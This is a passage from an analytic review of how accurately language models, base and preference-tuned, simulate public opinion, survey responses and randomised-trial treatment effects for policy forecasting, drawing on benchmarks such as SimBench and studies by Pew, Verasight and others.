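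The pairs of base and tuned models in these early results are approximate, because AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models and the companies described their training incompletely. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that differences between models in such tests largely disappeared after adjusting for systematic answering biases. Models tended towards balanced answers, and a model that spreads its answers evenly looks like a good match for any group whose members disagree, even if it has no information about their views.

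*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by setting 0 as the score for giving every option the same share. A score of 100 means that a model's spread of answers matches the human one exactly. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of opinions, judgements and choices. The best of 45 models, the tuned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after tuning. Tuning generally helped models with more than 10 billion parameters, but some smaller ones scored below 0 after it.

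The benefit of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers split evenly across the options. Across 13 pairs, tuning produced a gain of up to 40 points on questions with near-consensus. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss above that.

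With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Many contested policies divide people more evenly. The real answers to the zoning question in Morris's test have an entropy of 0.98, so going by the average pattern, a base model would have been the better choice. The tuned model should do better on a proposal that nearly everyone likes, such as free bus passes for pensioners.

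Hu and colleagues also split the average effect of tuning into two parts. They estimate a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from narrower answers. They used the method that works best for each kind of model, reading the probability of each answer option from base models and asking tuned models to state percentages. This is the right comparison for an analyst choosing a tool, but it mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of asking for percentages.

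In their experiments on choices and games, Binz and colleagues, and Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, read probabilities directly from both base and tuned models, a method that Hu and colleagues found clearly inferior for tuned models. Part of the base models' lead may therefore reflect the method. The method cannot easily explain why the lead reversed between the first and later rounds of the same game, since it did not change between rounds.

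Training on human data helped with opinions too, but what a model learned from one kind of data carried over only partly to another. Centaur scored 8.5 in SimBench, better than its base model but about half the ordinary tuned Llama's 16.6. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on different groups' answers to 3,229 Pew questions. On questions from other surveys, this training cut the distance between predicted and real answers by 32–46% compared with the best alternative method.

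### The direction of the shift

In a rare paired test, Lyman and colleagues found that tuned models expressed fewer negative opinions of groups than their base versions did. They wrote prompts in which a person with a given identity states an attitude toward a group, such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats, and had the models complete that person's opinion. A third of the prompts specified dislike. About a third of the base models' completions were negative, compared with about 9% of the tuned models'. When the prompts asked for opinions on cargo shorts instead, the base and tuned models did not differ significantly in negativity.

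This suggests that tuning suppresses hostility towards groups of people more than it suppresses criticism in general. A simulated driver might complain freely about the price of a road charge but say little against the cyclists who benefit from it. If much of the real opposition comes from resentment of another group, the forecast would be too favourable.

In a second study, Lyman and colleagues compared the models with people, using personas built from 1,322 participants in a US survey who had each written four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. The tuned models chose more positive, less negative and less extreme words than the base models. Tuning overcorrected the base models' bias in positive and negative tone, making the descriptions kinder than the participants' own. It also moved the extremity of the descriptions further from the human answers. The participants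 described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, and tuning removed most of that difference from the models' answers.

Tuning also improved how reliably the models followed instructions, and the tuned models' words usually reflected the writer's party about as clearly as people's did. However, the two kinds of model received slightly different prompts, and GPT-4o, itself a tuned model, judged the tone of the answers. The test also concerned descriptions of parties, and a person can describe opponents politely while rejecting their policies.

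### Predicting a vote and judging what is good for the voter

A tuned model's forecast can change greatly when the model is asked what would benefit people instead of what they want. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) tested this with two versions each of GPT-4o and Claude and invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how much the voter would gain or lose in the short and long term, then voted for the better outcome.

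Average support for increasing immigration was 59% when the models acted as delegates and 92% when they acted as trustees who gave strong weight to the long term. The researchers also recorded each model's default view by asking about the policy without describing a voter. On contested policies, votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles agreed with that default 19% of the time under the delegate instruction and 62% under the trustee instruction. For Democratic profiles, agreement fell from 92% to 86%.

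An official who asks "Would residents be better off with a road charge?" may therefore get the model's own assessment of the policy, presented as the residents' interests. If the model favours road pricing by default, its answer will please the official but be little help in predicting how people would vote.

The experiment shows that the models could separate a prediction about Republicans from their own default when the prompt clearly asked for a prediction. It included no base models, so it cannot show that tuning causes the shift. It also cannot show which instruction gives the more accurate forecast, because the voters were synthetic and there were no real votes for comparison.

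### Separating preference tuning from the rest of post-training

Most of these comparisons measure the combined effect of all post-training. Binz and colleagues found losses in reasoning and vision models, which suggests that preference tuning is not the only cause. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of preference tuning by controlling the training themselves.

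One study used answers that people had written on Reddit and StackExchange, and other users' votes on them. It trained several copies of the same model, one with equal weight on every answer, others with more weight on the popular answers, and others with more weight on the unpopular ones. It then measured how much probability each copy gave to human answers left out of training.

At full strength, weighting in either direction produced a worse fit to human answers than equal weighting in all four combinations of model and website. The researchers also randomly shuffled the weights among the answers to each question, and all 40 shuffled versions fit human answers worse than equal weighting too. The worse fit came from giving some human answers more weight than others, regardless of which ones.

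This agrees with the tuning formula, in which any reward that differs between answers moves a model away from its starting point. If the model starts as an accurate picture of people, every such move makes it less accurate, but a model that starts as a poor picture can improve. Yuan and colleagues observed both effects with direct preference optimization, a common form of preference tuning. Models that they had first fitted to human answers moved away from people in all four settings. Ordinary assistants that received the same training on human-written pairs produced more human-like text in three of the four.

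These experiments are the best evidence that preference tuning itself can make a model less like people. However, a loss of accuracy is weak evidence of rosiness, because favouring unpopular answers reduced accuracy to a similar degree. The models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), and the text consisted of forum answers, where length and style matter far more than in a choice between "support" and "oppose".

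### The missing test of signed error

None of these experiments measured whether tuning makes models forecast more support for policies that a client favours. Binz and colleagues scored likelihood; Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart scored correlation; and Hu and colleagues scored distance from the human answers. These scores do not show the direction of an error.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to the strongest commercial chatbots, because their developers do not release the base versions. Extrapolating from open models gives conflicting answers, because the base models' advantage in repeated games grew with model size, and so did the tuned models' advantage in SimBench.

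Researchers could use an open model family such as Olmo to test directly whether preference tuning makes forecasts too optimistic. They would give the model the same mix of harsh and generous proposals at each stage of its training, read its answers the same way each time, and compare them with a later survey. If the signed error in the client's favour jumped at the preference-tuning stage, that would be direct evidence of the effect.

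## Comparisons with opinion surveys

The most direct test of a synthetic forecast is to ask real people the same question. Researchers take a survey whose results are known, build personas that resemble its participants, have a chatbot answer the survey's questions as those personas, and compare its percentages with the survey's.

This design can show the direction of an error, which the laboratory comparisons did not measure. It rarely shows the cause, because nearly all such tests use finished chatbots without including a base model. Surveys are also an imperfect standard, because people give more respectable answers when they feel judged. If a model's answers look more respectable than the survey's, they may be even further from people's private views than the comparison suggests.

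### Pew's digital twins

In September 2026 Pew published an experiment on whether AI-generated data from digital twins can reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. Smith reports that the twins' errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. According to a second chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

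If nearly every twin gives an answer that only 65% of people give, the overall estimate is wrong by more than 30 points, but exaggerated group differences can leave the overall estimate correct. Suppose half of a city's residents drive, and 30% of drivers and 60% of non-drivers support the road charge. A synthetic sample that puts these figures at 10% and 80% still gives the correct citywide figure of 45%, but an official who relied on it would wrongly dismiss drivers as a source of support.

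Neither fault favours sponsors in general, because near-unanimity can exaggerate opposition as easily as support. Pew's findings are therefore evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate, but only weak evidence on whether they are too optimistic.

Pew has a professional interest in the question, since its work depends on interviews.

### Verasight's national tests

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic samples performing poorly. But it has published its prompts, and its reports include successes as well as failures.

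Morris reports that average errors in the firm's first experiment, which included the zoning question, ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. The firm then tried to improve the method with newer models, more information about each person and more personas.

In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) told the model to reason step by step and gave it each participant's real voting record. The fullest version also used GPT-5 and included the participant's view of President Trump's tariffs. A different set-up was the most accurate on each of the three questions they asked. The fullest version came within one point on voting intention for Congress but was the least accurate on Trump's approval. It missed by 11.3 points on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status. An agency that adjusted its prompts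 until the model's answers matched the last election result could make its policy forecasts worse.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes the firm's most elaborate attempt. The researchers drew 1,000 adult citizens from US census data. They used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews to assign each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a main source of news. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The error averaged 6.6 points but varied widely between questions.

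| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Voting intention for Congress | 1.8 |
| President Trump's job approval | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skilled workers | 4.1 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high earners | 6.1 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Trade-off between taxes, the deficit and social spending | 11.0 |
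| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are close to the best a survey of this size could achieve. When opinion splits evenly, a poll of 1,000 people misses by about 1.3 points on average through chance alone. Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, and a person's party, ideology and past vote almost determine the answer. Long public debate did not produce the same accuracy on single-payer health care and statehood for Washington, D.C., where the system missed by 6.5 and 8.8 points.

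Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger synthetic sample reduces random noise but doesn't correct the model's own errors. GPT-5.4 did about as well as its smaller version. Combining GPT with Claude left the overall error unchanged, which suggests that models from different companies make some of the same errors.

Asking the model to reason through each person's politics and background before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Adjusting the answers slightly towards the model's direct estimate for the whole country also helped, especially on recent events. The second result fits the earlier finding that chatbots describe a population better than they imitate its members.

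The prompt also gave GPT-5.4 expected rates of "don't know" answers, such as 18–35% for obscure policies. This addresses a serious fault of the first experiment, in which almost no synthetic respondents were unsure. For a new policy, however, the analyst would have to guess this rate.

Morris and colleagues reported these errors without their signs. The 9.2-point miss on deportation could have pleased the White House or its opponents.

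The method did worse outside politics. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) asked 2,000 Americans 52 questions from pollsters and market researchers, and had GPT-5.2 answer as each respondent. The average error was 14.5 points, and topic averages ranged from 12.1 on politics to 23.4 on health care. The error was 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests and 33 on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. On questions that allowed several answers, the model never chose 24 of the 77 options. Consultations often use that format, for example to ask residents which exemptions from a road charge they would want.

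### Trust in institutions in Chile

Good results extend beyond American party politics. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) compared synthetic answers with 1,482 face-to-face interviews from a 2024 Chilean national survey. On some questions about trust in institutions, the best models matched more than 90% of the participants' answers. GPT-4o, its smaller version and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick performed about equally well.

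GPT-4o mini's accuracy varied by subject. On a combined measure of how many answers it got right and how many it missed, it scored 40 percentage points higher on trust in political parties than on the baseline question, which asked about the country's current economy. It scored 18 points below the baseline on whether democracy is always preferable and 13 points below it on the economic outlook for the next year.

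A model's high score on trust questions may partly reflect agreement among Chileans. If 90% of people distrusted political parties, a model that answered "no confidence" for everyone would be right 90% of the time without using any information about individuals. Tuned models also did best on near-consensus questions in SimBench.

### Errors within parties and other groups

Accurate national totals can hide large errors that cancel out. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) built personas from more than 17,000 participants in a 2021 US survey and asked a wide range of models about 30 policies on subjects such as abortion, guns, health care and trade. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest average error, at 8 points, and the least accurate model had an average error of 24. The newer Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 9 points. The researchers chose a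 survey old enough for every model's training text to cover its period, so this was an easier test than forecasting reaction to a new policy.

Every model had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats, in line with Pew's result. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the median error was 25 points for Republicans and 12 for Democrats. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on party stereotypes. In 26 of 27 models, the simulated parties were further apart on a left–right scale than the real ones. A model that assumes all Republicans oppose carbon rules will underestimate Republican support for them.

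Shor and colleagues also review an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT reproduced national totals well but exaggerated political polarisation and misrepresented the links between people's traits and their opinions. Its answers changed considerably as OpenAI updated the model, so a forecast that passed a check might fail the same check months later.

Verasight's 2026 system erred in the opposite direction, putting both Democrats and Republicans too close to an even split, with average errors of 13.8 and 11.7 points. The method of collecting answers may explain the difference, because a persona that must pick one side turns a slight lean into a firm position, whereas GPT-5.4 gave probabilities, which could stay near 50%. This is only a guess, since the two studies also used different questions and models.

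Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, gave six models the profiles of 978 participants in a December 2024 survey and asked 20 questions, such as how worried the person was about global warming. They recorded the direction of each error, counting it as positive when the model overstated the person's concern about the climate. The models' answers had 27.9% less variance than the participants' answers.

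The direction of the error differed between groups. Compared with moderates, the models underestimated the concern of liberals by about 3 points on a 100-point scale and that of very conservative people by about 8. Compared with white participants, they overestimated the concern of Black participants by 3 points. All six models underestimated women's concern compared with men's, but the direction of the error for conservatives varied by model. Llama 3 overestimated their concern by 7.5 points, and GPT-5 underestimated it by 2.7.

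These figures compare one group's error with another's, so they do not show whether the models overstated the country's overall enthusiasm for climate action. Some of the groups were also tiny. Among very conservative Black participants, the models underestimated men's concern by 19 points and overestimated women's by 5, but the survey had only 105 Black participants of any ideology.

The results still matter to a government planning a carbon tax, because a single correction for the whole population would improve the estimates for some groups and worsen them for others. The right correction for one model could also be wrong for another.

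### Respectable answers to policy questions

If tuned models idealize people, they should overstate support for generous policies and understate it for harsh ones. In the closest test, *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) put ten questions from a 2020 US election survey to three tuned models. They judged that nine had a socially desirable answer. On health insurance, for example, the desirable answer was to increase government spending for people who cannot afford it, and the undesirable one was to decrease that spending.

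For a question like this, the researchers subtracted the share of real people who gave the desirable answer from the share of synthetic respondents who did. A gap of +0.2 means the synthetic share was 20 percentage points too high. For answers on a scale, they divided the difference between the average positions by the length of the scale.

| Model | Average gap | Questions with a negative gap |
|---|---|---|
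| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.224 | Climate change, gun regulation |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.187 | Gender roles |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.117 | Climate change, same-sex marriage |

The gap was negative in only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and question. A positive gap on health insurance makes the forecast too optimistic for a government that wants to spend more and too pessimistic for one that wants to cut spending, a reversal that idealization predicts. Sycophancy is a poor explanation because the prompts did not reveal which answer the researchers wanted.

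The desirable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so a political lean in the models could produce the same pattern. Two questions, on drug addiction and gender roles, divided left and right only weakly, so they provide a cleaner test. On drug addiction, none of the three models had a negative gap. On gender roles, the gap was +0.240 for the smaller Llama, +0.052 for the larger one and negative for GPT-4.1 mini.

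The choice of questions may also exaggerate the problem. The experiment followed an earlier study in which synthetic and real samples disagreed most on sensitive subjects, and many of the experiment's ten questions were sensitive. Li and colleagues found only a small average shift across a much larger set of questions. None of the ten questions concerned a plainly punitive measure, so the prediction that models will underestimate support for such measures remains largely untested.

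Chapala and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by changing the prompt. In one version, they asked what "this respondent" would think instead of "what do you think", and replaced loaded words with neutral ones. The average absolute gap fell from 0.314 to 0.249 for the smaller Llama and from 0.198 to 0.148 for GPT-4.1 mini, but rose from 0.178 to 0.221 for the larger Llama. Only the drop for the smaller Llama was clearly larger than chance variation between questions would produce.

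Other techniques did not narrow the gap, and some widened it. Survey researchers often promise people that nobody will judge their answers, which reduces the pressure to conform. The same promise widened GPT-4.1 mini's gap by 0.065, and an instruction to value logic and evidence widened it by 0.042. Perhaps asking for sincerity or careful reasoning makes the model behave more like a conscientious assistant and less like the person it is simulating.

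Chapala and colleagues suspect that the gap comes largely from developers' efforts to suppress harmful stereotypes. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because it included no base models.

There is less evidence of a general upward bias. González-Bustamante and colleagues cite Shrestha and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to answer policy surveys from several cultures. The synthetic answers agreed reasonably well with the real ones overall but had systematic positive biases, and their accuracy varied between cultures.

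### Machine bias

*Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest challenge to the idea of a consistent tilt. It found that models' answers to opinion polls were strongly biased and varied little on each topic, but that the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. Boelaert and colleagues think critics of synthetic respondents were right to be wary, but that many were probably wrong to blame social biases in the models' answers.

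If the direction of the error is random, many forecasts should not be too favorable on average, though any single one could be badly wrong. An analyst also could not correct the forecast for one policy by subtracting the error measured on another.

Idealization can be hard to distinguish from random error because it also produces errors in both directions, and the pattern appears only when the policies are sorted into generous and harsh. Chapala and colleagues sorted the answers first, and GPT-4.1 mini erred towards the desirable answer on eight of nine questions. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least eight would go towards the desirable answer about 2% of the time. But there were few questions, and they are not independent because several share a political theme.

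Morris and Leff also found no clear bias in either direction across the 305 answer options in their survey. This is almost no evidence about rosiness, because the shares for each question add up to 100%. Overestimating one answer means underestimating others by the same total, so the signed errors average out to zero however slanted the model is.

In the same survey, GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate common answers and overestimate rare ones. On average, an answer that 60% of people chose would get about 52% in the synthetic sample, and one that 3% chose would get between 5% and 6%. If questions about support for a policy follow this pattern, the model will underestimate support for popular policies and overestimate it for unpopular ones. A government with an unpopular plan would then get an overly optimistic forecast even from a model with no tendency to flatter or idealize. The near-unanimous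 answers from Pew's twins show that the pattern does not hold for every question.

### The same facts in a different order

Some of the apparent randomness may come from the prompt. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 200 personas 100 times, changing only the order in which each prompt listed the person's characteristics. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, and support for joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, ranged from 44% to 58%, so changing the order could change whether either policy appeared to have majority support. Across all 30 policies, the gap between the highest and lowest results ranged from 6 to 20 percentage points.

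Those ranges compare the most extreme of 100 runs. A typical run was much closer to the average. The standard deviation across runs was 1 to 4 points, and some of that spread may reflect chance in the model's answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may be steadier.

Even modest variation in results between prompts lets an analyst bias the forecast. An analyst who tries ten versions of a prompt and keeps the one that looks most plausible to the client will tend to choose a favourable result, whatever the model's own bias. Committing to one prompt before seeing any results prevents this.

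### Policies that nobody has polled

A synthetic forecast is most useful when no poll exists. A chatbot isn't needed to estimate the president's approval rating, because several new polls appear every week. An agency with a new proposal has no existing polls to consult, and it may have to decide before a survey can be completed.

A model has the least information about new local proposals, because its training text contains no poll results on them and little argument about them. Many residents have no opinion yet, so the size of the undecided group matters as much as the balance between the two sides. Party affiliation may also predict opinion poorly, and standard personas leave out facts that may matter more, such as whether someone drives to work.

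New policies are easier to forecast when they quickly become party issues, because the model can infer most people's views from their politics. Verasight's 2026 system was off by 5.4 points on opinion of Trump's pardons for the January 6 rioters, compared with 11.0 points on the budget trade-off.

Telling the model about recent events can make its forecasts less accurate. When Morris and colleagues added current news to the prompts, accuracy fell on most questions. The news acted as an instruction about how to answer, and the personas' answers converged on the same view. A briefing written by the sponsor could do more damage, because the answers might converge on the sponsor's view. Training the model on survey answers about the new policy might be a better remedy, but it would require running the survey first.

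Accuracy on familiar questions does not show how large the error will be on an unfamiliar one. The error of a single Verasight system varied sevenfold between questions, and an analyst with no real answers for comparison cannot tell where a new proposal falls in that range. If a model forecasts 54% support for a road charge and the error could be 2 points or 12, an agency does not know whether most residents support or oppose the charge.

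## Comparisons with randomised trials of messages and interventions

A transport agency that plans to send residents a leaflet about its road charge needs to know how much the leaflet would change their opinions. Researchers measure this treatment effect with a randomised trial. They choose at random which residents read the leaflet, then subtract the average answer of those who didn't read it from the average answer of those who did.

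A simulated trial follows the same steps. The analyst adds the leaflet's text to some personas' prompts, leaves it out of the others, and subtracts one average from the other. The error in the forecast effect is therefore also a subtraction:

error in the effect = error with the leaflet − error without it

Suppose real support for a policy is 40% without a leaflet and 41% with it. A model that predicts 55% and 56% overestimates support by 15 points in both cases but still gets the leaflet's one-point effect right. Comparing a synthetic sample with an opinion survey reveals only the error without the leaflet, so a model that passes that check can still exaggerate the leaflet's effect.

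### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. Their human data came from an earlier trial that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to a comparison group. Some participants read that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming and that human activity is the main cause. Others wrote a letter for a child to read in 25 years, or learned that more and more people in their country were worried about the climate.

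The trial then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. It measured action with an online task through which participants could have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

Li and Ji gave each participant's profile to three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The profile included the person's age, gender, country, education, household possessions and political leanings. If the participant had received an intervention, the prompt also contained its text. As a benchmark, they used linear regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the same traits.

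The language models predicted individual people's answers almost as well as regression did, with average errors of 24.3 to 26.1 points, compared with 23.0 for regression. They were much worse at predicting effects. The table gives the average absolute error in the predicted effects, in points.

| Outcome | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
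| Policy support | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Action | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| All three | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 4.4 |

Li and Ji fitted a separate regression for each intervention, using real answers from people who had received it. An analyst forecasting reactions before an intervention goes out has no such answers, so the last column is a benchmark for accuracy, not an alternative forecasting method.

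Part of every error in the table also comes from the human data. With 62 countries and 12 groups, each group had about 80 people per country. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would shift the measured difference between two groups by about 2.5 points on average. Gemini's error of 3.3 points on policy support may therefore be close to the lowest achievable on these data, while the errors for GPT and Claude were well above that level.

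The direction of the errors is more informative for a sponsor. The models' average signed error in the level of policy support ranged from −0.55 to +8.63 points, so some simulations were almost right and others greatly overstated public support for climate policy. GPT also overstated the effect of the interventions on policy support, by 3.8 to 6.2 points depending on the type of intervention. Small samples are unlikely to explain this overstatement, because random errors from 62 countries would largely cancel out in an average.

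### Choosing a prompt by how well it matches opinion

An analyst without trial results can still compare prompts by checking which one best reproduces known opinions. Li and Ji imitated this procedure by trying five ways of improving the prompt on 5,093 people from the comparison group, then using two of the five in the full test.

One of the two added the real answers of six similar people from the same country. It gave the closest match to individual answers in all three models, so an analyst would have chosen it. But it increased the error in the effect for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7. The error rose even though the examples for treated personas came from people who had received the same intervention.

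The other prompt had the model infer the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It reduced the error in the estimated effect in eight of the nine combinations and lowered the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but it did not consistently improve the match with individual answers.

Two more climate trials had less dramatic results. In a trial of messages against climate disinformation, with 5,948 people in 12 countries, adding real people's answers to the prompt cut the error in the predicted effect from 26.5 to 19.3 points, while reasoning from values cut it to 4.3. In a trial of messages about scientific consensus, with 14,837 people in 27 countries, the error was about 3 points with every prompt. Choosing a prompt by how well it matches opinion does not always make forecasts of effects worse, but it did not lead to the best prompt in any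 of the three trials.

How accurately a model predicted opinion in a country was also a poor guide to how accurately it predicted treatment effects there. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two errors was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. An agency that checked a synthetic sample against its own country's polls would have learned almost nothing about how well the sample could predict the effect of a leaflet.

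### From attitudes to action

GPT and Gemini made their largest errors on action. Claude made a smaller error there, and it underpredicted action. A tendency to please a sponsor who wants more trees planted would not produce an underprediction.

One reason for the errors may be that simulated people act on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among the human participants and 0.39 among GPT's simulated ones. In a simple linear prediction, belief would therefore account for about 1% of the variation in action among real people and 15% among simulated ones. Li and Ji obtained the three outcomes in separate runs, so the higher correlation did not come from GPT matching its answers within one questionnaire.

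With a road charge, for example, a simulated driver who comes to worry about air quality might also start taking the bus, while a real driver with the same worry may keep driving. A similar gap between what people say and what they do affects forecasts of purchases.

Li and Ji then edited three of the interventions to see what GPT was responding to. In one version of the scientific-consensus message, they replaced human activity with natural cycles as the main cause of warming. The predicted effect on policy support fell by 3.7 points and the effect on belief by 4.5, as one would expect when the message argued the opposite case. Predicted action changed little and in no consistent direction.

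Telling GPT to infer attitudes and behaviour independently increased its error in predicting action for all three interventions, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. Warning it that behaviour usually changes less than opinion reduced the error by 2.1 points for the scientific-consensus message, but increased it by 8.1 points for an exercise in which participants wrote to themselves from the future.

The link between belief and action cannot be the whole explanation. The prompt that made GPT reason from values raised the correlation to 0.75, far above the human figure, yet it gave the lowest overall error in predicted effects.

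### What an overstated effect costs

Suppose the agency sends its leaflet to 200,000 residents at $1 each. The leaflet raises support by 1 percentage point, but the model forecasts 7 points. That 6-point overstatement is within the range of GPT's overstatements for climate policy.

cost per supporter gained = cost per resident reached / effect

| | Forecast | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support | 7 points | 1 point |
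| Supporters gained | 14,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per supporter | $14 | $100 |

If the agency could also hold neighbourhood meetings that win supporters at a known cost of $40 each, the forecast would lead it to choose the leaflet, which actually costs $100 per supporter. The error could also change the timing of a vote. An agency that starts with 45% support would expect the leaflet to raise it to a majority of 52%, but would get 46%.

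The same 6-point error distorts the cost estimate less when a message has a large effect. If the true effect were 10 points and the forecast 16, the real cost per supporter would be 1.6 times the forecast cost, rather than seven times. Political messages and public-information campaigns often have small effects, so even a modest overstatement can make them look like good value.

### Seventy survey experiments in the United States

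The best results for simulated trials come from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They used an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, and had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each experiment's materials. Researchers had registered their plans for each experiment in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Across 476 treatment effects, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

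The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot have been repeating results from that data. Prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also did well.

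But the predictions systematically overstated the size of the effects. Correlation can still be high in this case because it ignores scale. If four leaflets add 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a model forecasts 3, 6, 9 and 12, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is three times the actual effect.

Rescaling can correct an error of this kind. An analyst takes past experiments with known results, finds the multiplier that brings the forecasts closest to the real effects, and applies it to the new forecast. In the example, multiplying by one third corrects the error completely. Real forecasts also contain errors that no multiplier removes. If forecasts and real effects have a correlation of 0.85, the typical error after the best linear rescaling is still about half the spread of the real effects.

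The multiplier also has to suit the new message. If past experiments showed that forecasts were twice the real effects, the agency would cut its 7-point forecast to 3.5 points and expect to pay $29 per supporter. That estimate is more accurate than $14 but still far below the actual cost of $100.

A model that exaggerates effects can err against the sponsor as well as in its favour. If it triples every effect, it also triples any backlash, so an agency whose leaflet annoys people would get too pessimistic a forecast. The model would also overstate the success of a motorists' campaign against the charge. In practice, forecasts will often be too optimistic, because clients mostly test messages that they have good reason to think will help.

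The correlation of 0.85 may also overstate how well a model can choose between similar messages. The archive mixed experiments on many subjects, and a model can achieve a high correlation by distinguishing experiments with large effects from those with small ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large studies that test many interventions at once and so are closer to an agency's choice between ten leaflets. Those correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

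### Field experiments and differences between groups

Survey experiments measure what people say just after reading something, while field experiments measure what they do in everyday life. Evidence on how well language models predict the results of field experiments is mixed. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions in the 2024 working paper correlated only weakly with field results.

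Results were more encouraging in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), where an automated system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers with 78% accuracy. The task may have been easier, since a forecast can pick the right outcome and still get the size of the effect wrong. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of some of these experiments. Accuracy was very uneven, and experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were particularly hard to predict. A road charge could well be one of the harder cases, because it raises questions of fairness and of what other drivers are doing.

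Campaigns often want to know which message suits which audience, but simulated trials are also weaker at predicting this. Anthis and colleagues note that GPT-4 also did poorly at predicting how effects differed by gender or ethnicity. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues found a similar weakness when they repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76% of main effects, such as whether a message works overall, but only 47% of interactions, such as whether it works better when a second condition is present. A simulated trial might therefore correctly predict that a leaflet helps but mislead the agency about which neighbourhoods should receive it.

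### Digital twins in 19 new studies

Digital twins should do better, because each is built from detailed information about a real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created twins of 1,784 Americans by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes.

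The extra information barely improved individual accuracy. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, personas with only 14 demographic facts 0.746, the model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The twins were better than demographic personas at telling people apart, but the correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.20. For a typical outcome, the twins' average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues liken to the error from surveying roughly ten people.

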